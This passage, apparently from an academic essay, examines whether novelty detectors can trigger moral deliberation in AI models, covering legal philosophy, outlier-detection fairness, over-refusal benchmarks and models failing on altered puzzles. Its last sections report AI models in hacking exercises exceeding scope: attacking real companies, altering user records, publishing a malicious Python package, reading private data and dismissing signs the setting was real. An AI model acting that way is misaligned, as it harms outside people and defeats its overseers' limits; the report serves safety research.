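Deliberation, once triggered, may not improve moral judgment. Greene cites an experiment in which professional philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had first considered a case like the switch. He concludes that they were adjusting their principles to fit verdicts they had already reached. In a 2017 article, he adds that long deliberation may only produce a compromise between good and bad instincts. Premise 4 of the argument for the trigger, that deliberation does better than fast judgment on flagged cases, is therefore less secure for moral questions than for drones.

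### Which objections apply to an AI system

Some of these objections depend on facts about people. Dale's argument from variety mostly does not apply to an AI system, because every copy of a model has the same training history and a designer needs to know only what is new to that model. The problem of self-knowledge also changes. Nobody can search the upbringing of a person or her ancestors, but a developer, though usually not an outsider, could search a model's training record for cases in which someone consented under pressure, count them and check what feedback the model received.

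Pretraining text contains centuries of argument about lying, but pretraining corrects a model's predictions of words, not its moral judgments. Later training does correct its conduct, but on a much narrower set of examples. A subject can therefore be common in pretraining text even though the model has had almost no practice handling it with feedback.

Butterfill's objection holds up. A record of the cases a model was trained on doesn't show what the model learned from them. It may have learned a principle that extends to new cases, or a shortcut that fails on cases very similar to those in the record.

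Dale's driving example also still applies, because the developer has to decide what to search for. The care worker's question about the robot cat would seem new if a search of the examples used to train the assistant's conduct found none about robot pets, but the same examples might include thousands about comforting people with something untrue. The developer can choose between these counts only by deciding what matters about the robot cat. Complete access to the record would therefore show what the training included, but not whether the question is morally new.

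### Rules, reasons and precedents

Other writers have approached new cases through rules instead of instincts. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty "open texture" and traced it to two limits on rule-makers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled their aims. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether to give up a little peace so that children can play with an electric toy car, so somebody has to decide when a child brings one.

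Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule should apply, because a memorial may not threaten the rule's purpose at all. Although Hart and Fuller disagreed about how to interpret rules, their examples together show that a case can raise an unforeseen question whether or not it clearly fits the rule's wording.

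Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but a promise extracted by threats may be no reason at all. On this view, someone can know how each feature of a case usually counts without knowing how they count together. Some philosophers reply that the real reason was always "a promise freely given", which never changes its force. On either account, a learner has to discover that threats affect whether a promise gives a reason to act.

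Casuistry is the practice of judging a new case by comparing it with "paradigms", cases on which people already agree, and asking which one it resembles most. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), write that this is difficult when a paradigm fits only ambiguously, or when several apply and conflict. Usury is one of their historical examples. Medieval moralists condemned charging interest to a neighbour in need. As commerce grew, they had to decide whether a person who put money into a merchant's venture for a guaranteed return was more like a moneylender or a business partner.

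An ambiguous fit with a paradigm is a better sign of novelty than a conflict between paradigms, since the same conflict can last for centuries. Casuistry resembles a detector that looks for the nearest past case, but they judge closeness differently. A casuist goes by the considerations that decided the earlier case, whereas an embedding may place two loans close together because both documents mention ships.

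Technology can also unsettle a concept on which many judgments depend. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped too. Doctors had little need to decide which of these losses amounted to death. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating in patients whose brains would never recover. Rules about burial, inheritance and organ donation all used the word "dead", but they were written without such patients in mind. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death.

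### A working definition

These accounts support the definition used so far, that a situation is morally new when it has a morally relevant feature, or combination of features, for which training did not shape the system's moral judgments.

Novelty is relative to a system, as Dale's examples suggest, so a case may be new to one model but familiar to its successor. A feature is morally relevant if it affects what the system ought to do or why. Training shapes a system's judgment about a feature if the training includes enough cases, with feedback, for the system to learn what moral difference the feature makes.

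Butterfill asks what experience has to be adequate *for*. If the answer were "for getting the case right", it would be trivially true that instincts fail on unfamiliar problems. The definition used here does not mention mistakes, so a system can get a morally new case right, by luck or because a principle it learned happens to extend to it. Whether fast judgment does worse on new cases therefore remains an open question that evidence can help answer.

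Simple algebra shows why combinations cause trouble. Let *A* and *B* each be 1 if a case has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, and suppose that the right verdict is a score

*v* = *aA* + *bB* + *cAB*.

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two features alone, and *c* is the extra effect of having both. There are three ways in which training can leave a gap:

- **A new feature.** If no training case had *B*, the system cannot learn *b*. The comforting object that only seems to be alive may be an example.
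- **A new combination.** If some cases had *A* and others had *B*, but none had both, the system can learn *a* and *b* but not *c*. A system that has met promises and threats separately has not learned what a threat does to a promise.
- **A new separation.** If *A* and *B* always occurred together, the system can learn only the total, *a* + *b* + *c*. Ventilators created such a case by separating a heartbeat from a working brain.

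The last pattern also fits Greene's account of the footbridge. Suppose a learner has met only acts that were both violent and harmful on balance, which scored −10, and acts that were neither, which scored 0. These training cases don't determine the score *a* of a violent act with the best possible result. A consequentialist would set *a* at 0, while someone who thinks violence is wrong in itself would make it strongly negative. Greene is right that the instinct against pushing has not been tested on violent acts of this kind, but it does not follow that the instinct is wrong, and showing that it is takes a moral argument, as Lott says.

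The algebra also answers Dale's remark that no two decisions are ever the same. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so any modest set of cases will lack almost all of the combinations. Most of the missing ones raise no new moral question, because their features don't affect how much the others matter. For example, a resident's dependence on the relative who asked for her consent may change how much weight that consent should get, but the colour of her cardigan does not. Even with the definition, deciding which combinations deserve attention takes moral judgment.

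The care home's incident log is hard to classify. Falsifying a record to hide neglect is an old wrong, and a model's training may well have covered it. If the training also included edits that looked clerical but removed evidence, the log is not morally new, and an assistant that changes the date has failed to recognise a familiar kind of case. If the training kept clerical edits entirely separate from falsified records, the combination is new. The request could need deliberation in either case, but a perfect detector of moral novelty would catch it only in the second.

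### New, hard, important or uncertain

People often call a moral problem "new" when it is only difficult or serious. The examples below separate novelty from difficulty and seriousness. They assume an assistant whose training covered ordinary care and medical ethics but not machines that pass for living things.

| Question | Morally new? | Hard? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should staff call an ambulance for a resident who is choking? | No | No | Yes |
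| Should a doctor tell a dying man his prognosis if he has not asked? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May staff let a resident with dementia believe that a robot cat is alive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must a resident tell her bridge partner that the cat on her lap is a robot? | Yes | No | No |

Doctors and families have disagreed for generations about the question about the dying man, and no number of training examples would make it easy, because honesty and kindness conflict in it. It may well deserve deliberation, but a trigger based on novelty would not flag it. The question about the bridge partner is new to this assistant, but a moment's thought is enough to answer it.

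Moral novelty is no better than statistical novelty as a guide to a situation's importance, which depends on what is at stake. Calling an ambulance matters enormously but raises no new moral question, and reasoning about it at length would only waste time.

Whether a case is new depends on how it compares with the assistant's training, not on how uncertain the assistant is. An assistant may be unsure whether a resident agreed to share a room simply because the form is illegible. It needs to ask someone, but the case isn't morally new. An assistant may also be confident in a new case. If its training included only real animals, it may recommend a robot cat without hesitation because it has learned that pets comfort people.

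## Unusual inputs that raise no new moral question

A request can be statistically new, morally new, both or neither. The examples below assume the same care-home assistant, whose training included no machines that pass for living things.

| | Morally familiar | Morally new |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistically familiar** | The cook wants friendlier wording for an ordinary lunch menu. | A carer wants a birthday card "from the cat" for a resident who does not know that her cat is a robot. |
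| **Statistically new** | The cook wants friendlier wording for a menu in a rare dialect. | A son wants help building a synthetic voice of his dead father to telephone his mother every evening. |

Premise 3 of the argument for the trigger, that the detector measures morally relevant likeness, requires most requests to fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The trigger misses requests like the birthday card and wrongly flags requests like the dialect menu, unless the latter need deliberation for another reason, such as a difficult calculation.

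Many kinds of input belong in the bottom-left cell. A text can be unusual in its language, layout, length, spelling or subject, and few of these differences affect how anyone should be treated. For example, a caretaker might paste in a boiler's error codes, or a grandson might ask for a limerick in Cornish about a stairlift. In a physical example from AESOP, the drone's detector flagged the keyboard on the ground and its reasoner dismissed it.

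### The best case for treating the unusual as a warning

Some evidence suggests that unusual requests and troubling ones largely coincide. Ganguly and colleagues built a safety filter that learns only what harmless prompts look like and flags anything that departs from them. They argue that legitimate requests, though varied, occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space, and that people with harmful aims tend to write prompts that fall outside it. Because the filter needs no list of known harms, it might catch harms that nobody has thought to list, much as a trigger for moral novelty would need to.

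The filter embeds each prompt with three different models. For each embedding, it draws a ball around every stored safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's *k* nearest safe neighbours, and checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by the nearest of the other incoming prompts, and checks whether any stored safe prompts fall inside and what share do. These four measures on three embeddings give twelve numbers. A statistical model fitted to the numbers from safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's numbers are.

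Ganguly and colleagues tested the filter on 18 benchmarks. Their most striking result was on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. When set to catch 95% of these posts, the filter wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for what they call the best baseline. They also report 75% fewer over-refusals on OR-Bench, a test built from safe prompts that sound dangerous.

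Both comparisons make the filter look better than it is. The 75.2% figure is for a safety model called DuoGuard, but the commercial service Perspective API flagged only 51.7% on the same test. The 75% reduction is measured against older novelty detectors, and the safety model Llama Guard did better than the new filter. The table shows the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged when each system catches 95% of the harmful ones, using the better of the filter's two versions.

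| Test | Filter | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench | 22.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The OffensEval result is still impressive, but the test was easier than it sounds. The harmless prompts came from the same collections of instructions and questions that the filter had learned from, while the harmful texts came from social media, so the filter was never tested on harmless social media posts. The filter also scored an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that break human-resources policies, but the comparison was again with general prompts, so a filter that merely flagged personnel matters as unusual would also have scored well.

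For OR-Bench, Ganguly and colleagues retrained the filter on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts, so alarming-sounding but innocent prompts were already typical inputs when they tested it. The result therefore doesn't show how many of these prompts the filter would flag if it hadn't been trained on similar ones, which is the situation a novelty trigger has to handle.

The filter was nearly useless on XSTest, which contains short harmful questions worded much like harmless ones. In another test, the "safe" and "harmful" texts were pairs of chatbot answers that often differed by a few words, and every method performed at about chance level.

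The filter also depends on the other prompts that arrive with the one it is checking. Without the two measures that use other incoming prompts, it wrongly flagged 21% to 35% of harmless prompts across four tests, compared with less than 2% with all four measures. In the benchmarks, each harmful prompt came with many others from the same collection. A morally new request that arrived alone among ordinary ones would have no related prompts to help the filter detect it.

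Even where the filter succeeds, most of what it flags is statistically new but raises no new moral question. Insults and threats are wrong for familiar reasons, and safety training covers them at length. None of the benchmarks tests whether the filter detects requests like the birthday card, which look ordinary but do raise a new moral question.

Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining the filter with a reasoning model. The filter would handle clear outliers, and the model would reason about cases near the boundary, where the answer depends on context and intent. A novelty trigger would do the reverse, using reasoning for the outliers.

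### What happens when morally new requests are rare

In an invented example, an assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are morally new, and a detector flags 5% of the other 999,000. If a flag is right only when the request is morally new, 49,950 flags are wrong, however many of the morally new requests the detector also flags.

| Morally new requests flagged | Caught | Missed | All flags | Flags that are right | Flags per case caught |
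|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (blind to moral novelty) | 50 | 950 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 250 | 750 | 50,200 | 0.5% | 201 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 50,900 | 1.9% | 54 |

A blind detector catches 50 cases, as many as picking 5% of requests at random would. The detector in the middle row catches five times as many but still misses three-quarters of the cases. The detector in the bottom row misses very few, but about 98% of its flags are wrong.

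If π is the share of requests that are morally new, *t* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the share of the rest that it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

If *t* is 95%, half the flags would be correct only if *f* fell from 5% to about 0.1%, or if morally new requests made up 5% of all requests instead of 0.1%. Even if *f* fell to the filter's best published figure of 2.0%, only about 4.5% of the flags would be correct.

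A useless detector is also hard to recognise, because few of the flags from any detector are morally new requests. All three detectors raise about 50,000 flags. On average, a sample of 100 would include 0.1 morally new requests if it came from the blind detector and 1.9 if it came from the best one. To tell the two apart with any confidence, somebody would have to review hundreds of flags and judge correctly which ones raised a new moral question.

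### Why odd acts look wrong

Reviewers may find that judgment difficult, because people easily mistake oddness for wrongness. Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, raised this problem about scenarios that psychologists had used to argue that people judge harm and "impurity" through different mental processes. The impurity scenarios were weirder and less severe than the harm scenarios. One questionnaire in this field, for example, asks about surgery to add a small tail to one's spine. People may therefore have judged the two sets differently because of weirdness instead of impurity. The psychologist Jesse Graham disputed that conclusion, but anyone who tests a moral trigger on strange scenarios would face the same confound.

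People also treat common behaviour as more acceptable. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) had participants watch others play a game in which each player could invest money for the group's benefit or keep it. According to Karolinska Institutet's account of the work, *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants judged generous choices more moral than selfish ones. But they judged either kind of choice more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it. Whether participants would pay to punish selfishness also depended on how common it was.

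The effect is stronger for some kinds of act than for others. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in which 2,671 people rated various behaviours before and after learning that either 20% or 80% of people engaged in them. Ratings rose for behaviours described as common and fell, by a smaller amount, for those described as uncommon. Beliefs about fairness and convention shifted more than beliefs about harm. The rarity of a request may therefore affect a reviewer's judgment of whether it is fair or proper more than their judgment of whether it would injure someone. The participants came from online samples and judged a limited set of everyday behaviours.

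The confusion may extend beyond explicit judgment. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas reported in 2015 that people automatically associate "common" with "moral" and mix the two up when they try to recall what they have read.

Ordinary language makes the problem worse, because the word "normal" covers both what is common and what is good. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked separate groups of people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of 20 things. For daily hours of television, the mean answers were 4.0 for the average amount, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount lay between the other two.

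Bear and Knobe then showed people 100 examples of an invented hunting tool, each with a length and a grade for how well it worked. When participants adjusted a picture to make a "normal" tool, both the average length and the best length influenced them. Participants asked to make an "average" tool were not drawn towards the best length. People can therefore keep the statistical idea separate when they are asked about it specifically. A developer who asks reviewers to mark requests that are "not normal" will get a mixture of requests that are unusual and requests that the reviewers disapprove of, and a novelty detector checked against those marks may appear to track morality better than it does.

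Ganguly and colleagues' filter deliberately combines statistical and moral novelty. People had chosen its reference prompts as safe, so "typical" meant typical of acceptable requests. No one has reviewed a home's traffic in this way, so an input can be typical of that traffic without being acceptable.

### Who sets off the false alarms

False alarms affect some of a system's users more than others. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that mainstream behaviour tends to correlate with majority identities, so detectors of unusual behaviour risk flagging minorities much more often.

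A request can look unusual simply because it comes from a small group. Suppose the care home has stored 10,000 requests, 40 of them from staff who write in a regional dialect, and its embeddings are sensitive to dialect. A detector that measures the distance to the 50th-nearest stored request must then compare every dialect request with one written differently, so even the most routine dialect request looks unusual.

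An overall rate can hide the imbalance. *FairOD* (2020) defines a separate flag rate for each group:

*P*(flag | group).

If the dialect writers send 4% of new requests and the detector flags half of those requests, an overall flag rate of 5% means it flags only 3.1% of everyone else's.

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested four detectors, one built for fairness, on simulated people. They began with two groups of 1,000 in which genuinely risky people were equally common. They altered the data for one group by removing members at random, removing some of its risky members, making its measurements noisier or having some members pass as members of the other group. All four detectors treated the groups unfairly under some of these changes, though they differed in which changes affected them most.

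Better data collection would not fully fix this. Ding and colleagues note that groups can differ naturally in size, spread and internal variety, and that these differences cause unfairness when they conflict with a detector's assumptions about what an outlier looks like.

Their definition of fairness also bears on premise 3. A detector is fair if, once the relevant features are known, neither group membership nor anything else changes the chance of a flag:

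*P*(flag | all features) = *P*(flag | relevant features).

In a simulation, the researchers decide which features are relevant. The designer of a moral trigger has no such ready-made list.

Safety filters in use or on offer also wrongly flag harmless text, although most look for resemblance to harmful text rather than rarity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) attributes these errors to surface features that harmless speech shares with abuse, including dialect grammar, reclaimed slurs, affectionate swearing and banter. The best-documented errors affect African American English. English has more data than any other language, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause.

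*Not Safe for All* (2026) describes an audit that tested image generators' safety filters with prompts in five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. Another filter's rate of detecting harmful prompts was about 2 points lower for one dialect.

An input can be rare because earlier filtering removed similar text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that filters for pretraining text disproportionately remove African American writing. This makes African American dialect rarer in the remaining text, so any detector that uses that text as its reference distribution will score the dialect as more novel.

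Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that AI-text detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native writers. The essays used a limited range of words, which made them predictable, and the detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI writing. A novelty detector based on perplexity would flag unpredictable text instead, so it might pass these essays but flag another second-language writer whose grammar is unusual.

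### When a false alarm costs only extra thought

Defenders of the trigger can reply that these false alarms matter little, because each one only requires some extra thought. The assistant considers the dialect menu for a few seconds, finds nothing wrong and rewrites it. If mishandling a morally new request is bad enough, it may be worth deliberating 200 times to catch one.

By the earlier inequality, if deliberation gains nothing on the false alarms, the trigger is worth using when the average gain from deliberating on a morally new request, (*p* − *q*) × *L*, exceeds about 200 times the burden of deliberating once, or 54 times with the detector that catches 95%. Deliberation that takes a few seconds of computing could easily meet that condition when a resident's safety is at stake.

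The reply holds if a flag only triggers more reasoning, and that reasoning takes little compute and doesn't change good answers. Even then, at 20 seconds each, 49,950 false alarms would keep users waiting for about 280 hours in total. In the example above, the dialect writers would wait on half of their requests and their colleagues on about 3%.

Extra analysis can also make a harmless request look more harmful. Ganguly and colleagues added a language model's written safety analysis to each prompt before computing the embeddings. On OR-Bench, this raised the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 22% to 33% in one version of the filter and from 25% to 41% in the other. They think the model's safety labels made borderline prompts resemble harmful ones. The filter still made the final decision in that test, so a model that reasons to its own answer might avoid the problem.

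The reply fails if a flag leads to a refusal, a report or a review of the user. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proves that modest differences in how closely a system monitors two groups can produce very unequal numbers of false alerts when the same threshold applies to both. Suppose that the care home reviews any employee who receives at least five flags in a month, and that flags arrive independently. An employee who averages one flag a month has a 0.4% chance of a review. A dialect writer who averages three has an 18% chance, about 50 times as high.

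Equal treatment would then require a higher threshold for people the detector flags more often. If the home raised the detector's own threshold for dialect writers, they would face fewer reviews, but the assistant would also deliberate less often on their requests, including any that were morally new. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* warns of the same trade-off in content filters, where lowering the sensitivity for a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection.

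## Familiar-looking requests with unfamiliar stakes

Someone can review a flagged request and see that it was a false alarm, but a request the detector misses is never flagged. If the detector misses a problem with a request for a birthday card "from the cat", the assistant writes the card and nobody reviews it.

Sometimes the morally important fact is in the input but barely changes the detector's score, and a better detector might catch it. If the fact is not in the input at all, no detector can score it, so the system has to look for it.

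### One changed fact in a well-known story

In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) slightly altered famous puzzles and medical ethics cases. Mount Sinai, where some of the researchers work, gives the example of a 1970s puzzle in which a boy and his father are in a car accident and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version stated that the surgeon was the father, but some commercially available models still answered that she was the mother.

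In the other example, religious parents refused a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Both changes make the case easier. Once the parents consent, as they normally do in medicine, the doctors no longer face a dilemma. The altered case is therefore not morally new, and the models mistook an ordinary case for a famous one. They missed a moral difference, but it did not raise the stakes. A model with the same habit might approve a treatment because the case reads like routine consent, even though the patient withdrew consent in the last line. That error would be more dangerous, but resolved dilemmas are only indirect evidence that models make it.

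The habit also appears outside ethics. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple written problems in Chinese and changed a phrase or so in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The table shows some of the scores out of 100.

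| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning | 77 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without long reasoning | 74 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with long reasoning | 82 | 24 |

Scores fell by 52 points on average across all the models tested. Long reasoning helped Claude and Gemini on the original problems but made almost no difference on the altered ones. This counts against premise 4, that deliberation does better than fast judgment on flagged cases. Even if a detector had flagged every altered problem, making these models think longer would have raised their scores very little.

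The models might have treated the changes as typing errors. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling them that each problem was correct as written and should be read literally. Scores still dropped by an average of 47 points. The instruction also made some models too strict on the original problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on these fell from 82 to 44, and on questions about whether a game was fair, models sometimes questioned the definition of "fairness" instead of answering.

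These models are now old, but several leading models from 2026 had the same weakness. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred adults averaged 50.5% on the original riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

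Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually detected that the trick was gone. The other models each looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the experiment shows that fast judgment still failed in this way, but it doesn't show whether extended reasoning would have corrected the 2026 models' mistakes.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each and asking for the rest. Memorising a riddle multiplied the odds of answering it correctly by 1.43, but multiplied the odds for its altered version by 0.76. In such cases, a trigger based on unfamiliarity would prompt the least deliberation where the model is most likely to go wrong, on text closest to what it has memorised.

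A detector that flags a single very surprising word in otherwise memorised text might catch changes that a detector averaging over the whole text would miss. Suppose a model has memorised a 20-word riddle and predicts each word with a probability of 0.9, which gives a perplexity of 1.1. If somebody replaces one word with another that the model gives a probability of 0.001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises only to about 1.6, still far below that of ordinary prose. Looking for single surprising words would work for famous dilemmas, but not for the care home's incident log, which no model has memorised.

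### A decisive fact outside the text

Suppose a carer asks the assistant to write to a resident's daughter about a large withdrawal from her mother's account. The request is routine if the daughter manages the account. But if a court removed her from that role last week and the order is in another file, the letter could help her take the money. The carer's request is worded the same in both cases, so a detector based only on the wording must give both the same score. As with the missing facts in HiL-Bench, the assistant will find out about the order only if it looks for it.

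Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether models inspect safety evidence when they don't have to. Each model could launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection, immediately or inspect the evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When a report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and OpenAI's o3 48%.

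The models inspected much more often when a problem could be severe. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of cases when the impact would be negligible and in 89% when it would be high. The probability of a problem had much less effect. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, although the models appealed to expected value in nearly all their explanations.

By the models' own reasoning, the choice in many of these cases should have depended on the probability of a problem. If every problem would make the launch fail, inspecting turns a loss of 150 points into zero, so its expected benefit is 150 points times that probability. That is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. If inspecting deducts 30 points, it is worth doing at 70% but not at 10%.

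This result matters for novelty triggers because unfamiliarity is a proxy for the probability of a problem, not its severity. If models respond to a novelty flag as weakly as they responded to a stated probability, the flag may not make them investigate further.

Losing points for inspecting also had a strong effect. In 50 scenarios that Tafveez selected, all four models always inspected when it was free and carried no further duties. When it meant losing 60 points, they inspected between 18% and 72% of the time. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had often skipped inspection in them, so these rates are probably lower than usual. Models that inspected mostly acted well on what they found. When the finding called for cancelling the launch, they handled it correctly in 88% to 100% of cases.

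### When a picture changes what a request means

The decisive fact can also be in an attachment. For example, a carer might ask how to block a draughty vent and attach a photograph showing that the vent supplies air to a gas heater. The question and the photograph may both look harmless, but blocking the vent could poison the residents with carbon monoxide.

Several tests use combinations like this. Multimodal Situational Safety (2024) pairs the same kind of question with pictures of settings in which it is safe to answer and settings in which it is not. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test, Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output, in which text and images that are harmless separately can lead to an unsafe answer together. The paper also uses a later test, HoliSafe, which covers five combinations of safe and unsafe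 text and images. This lets researchers compare dangers that arise only from the combination with those visible in the text or the picture alone.

If a verdict is *aA* + *bB* + *cAB*, as in the earlier algebra of moral features, a filter that checks the text (*A*) and the picture (*B*) separately can find that *a* and *b* are both zero and miss *c*, the effect of the two together. A detector that embeds the text and picture together has the information it needs, but it may still miss the danger because a question about a draught with a photograph of a vent resembles many ordinary questions about home repairs.

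*MCBench* (2026) extends the idea to three sources. A model receives an image, a sound clip and something a person has said, and must use all three to judge whether the situation is safe. The test pairs unsafe scenarios with safe ones, so a model cannot do well by treating everything as dangerous.

All these tests check whether a model notices a decisive combination. The harms are often old, as with fumes from a heater, and passing does not show that a model can handle a new moral question.

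### Harmless steps and repeated acts

A harmful plan can also consist of harmless steps. Somebody at the care home might ask the assistant for a letter of authority template, then a summary of a resident's regular payments, then a note telling the bank about a new address. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they could be preparation for emptying the resident's account.

If all the requests come in one conversation, a detector could score the conversation as a whole. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests models on dialogues in which the user's intent develops over several turns and the important clues are in an image. Stronger models were more likely to detect danger when given the image itself than when given only text. For LLaVA-7B, a small open model, replacing the image with text did not improve its recognition of the user's intent, which suggests that difficulty interpreting images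 was not its main problem.

If the person spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' assistants, each assistant receives only a fragment that looks harmless on its own. Even a better detector cannot catch the pattern unless somebody combines the records, which reduces users' privacy.

Scale can similarly change the stakes of a routine act. Suppose the assistant advises a carer to skip a sleeping resident's 3 a.m. check, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the resident has fallen and must wait until morning for help. For one resident on one night, that may be a reasonable risk to take for unbroken sleep. If the assistant gives the same advice for 20,000 residents every night, about 73 people a year will fall and wait until morning for help.

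The risk to each resident has not changed, but the advice has become a policy that nobody consciously adopted. It raises questions that one carer's decision about one resident does not, such as who should have been consulted and who is responsible for the 73. No single request contains the number 20,000. The company that runs the assistant could count how often it gives the advice, but the copy answering one carer cannot.

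### The exercises that reached real systems

A capture-the-flag exercise is a standard test of hacking skill. A model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve hidden data, the "flag", from a target machine. The task requires breaking into the target, so an action that would normally be a crime is routine. The break-in is acceptable only if the target belongs to the exercise.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth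 incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted signs that the setting was real | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the run studied most closely, it downloaded and altered user records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
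| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a security company's database | Described most of them as simulated and ignored nearly all the rest | Time ran out while it prepared another package |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Investigated and concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
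| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read a person's private information | Treated nearly everything as part of the exercise | It used up its budget of tokens |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task after accidentally making its target unreachable. The command for giving up didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

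In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### Two explanations of the same events

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had false information about their setting and, according to Anthropic, believed it, "arguably reasonably". Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that an exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself, but warned against drawing conclusions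 from three incidents.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) combined the operational explanation with two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also advised testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the setting. An instruction still applies if the tester is wrong about the setting.

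In its September assessment, Anthropic put more weight on the models' faults, which it now called biased reasoning and recklessness. It conceded that the models' writing did not justify its strong claims about their beliefs.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier context, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It called the evidence simulated after 72% of them. After the rest, it didn't address whether the evidence was real or simulated.

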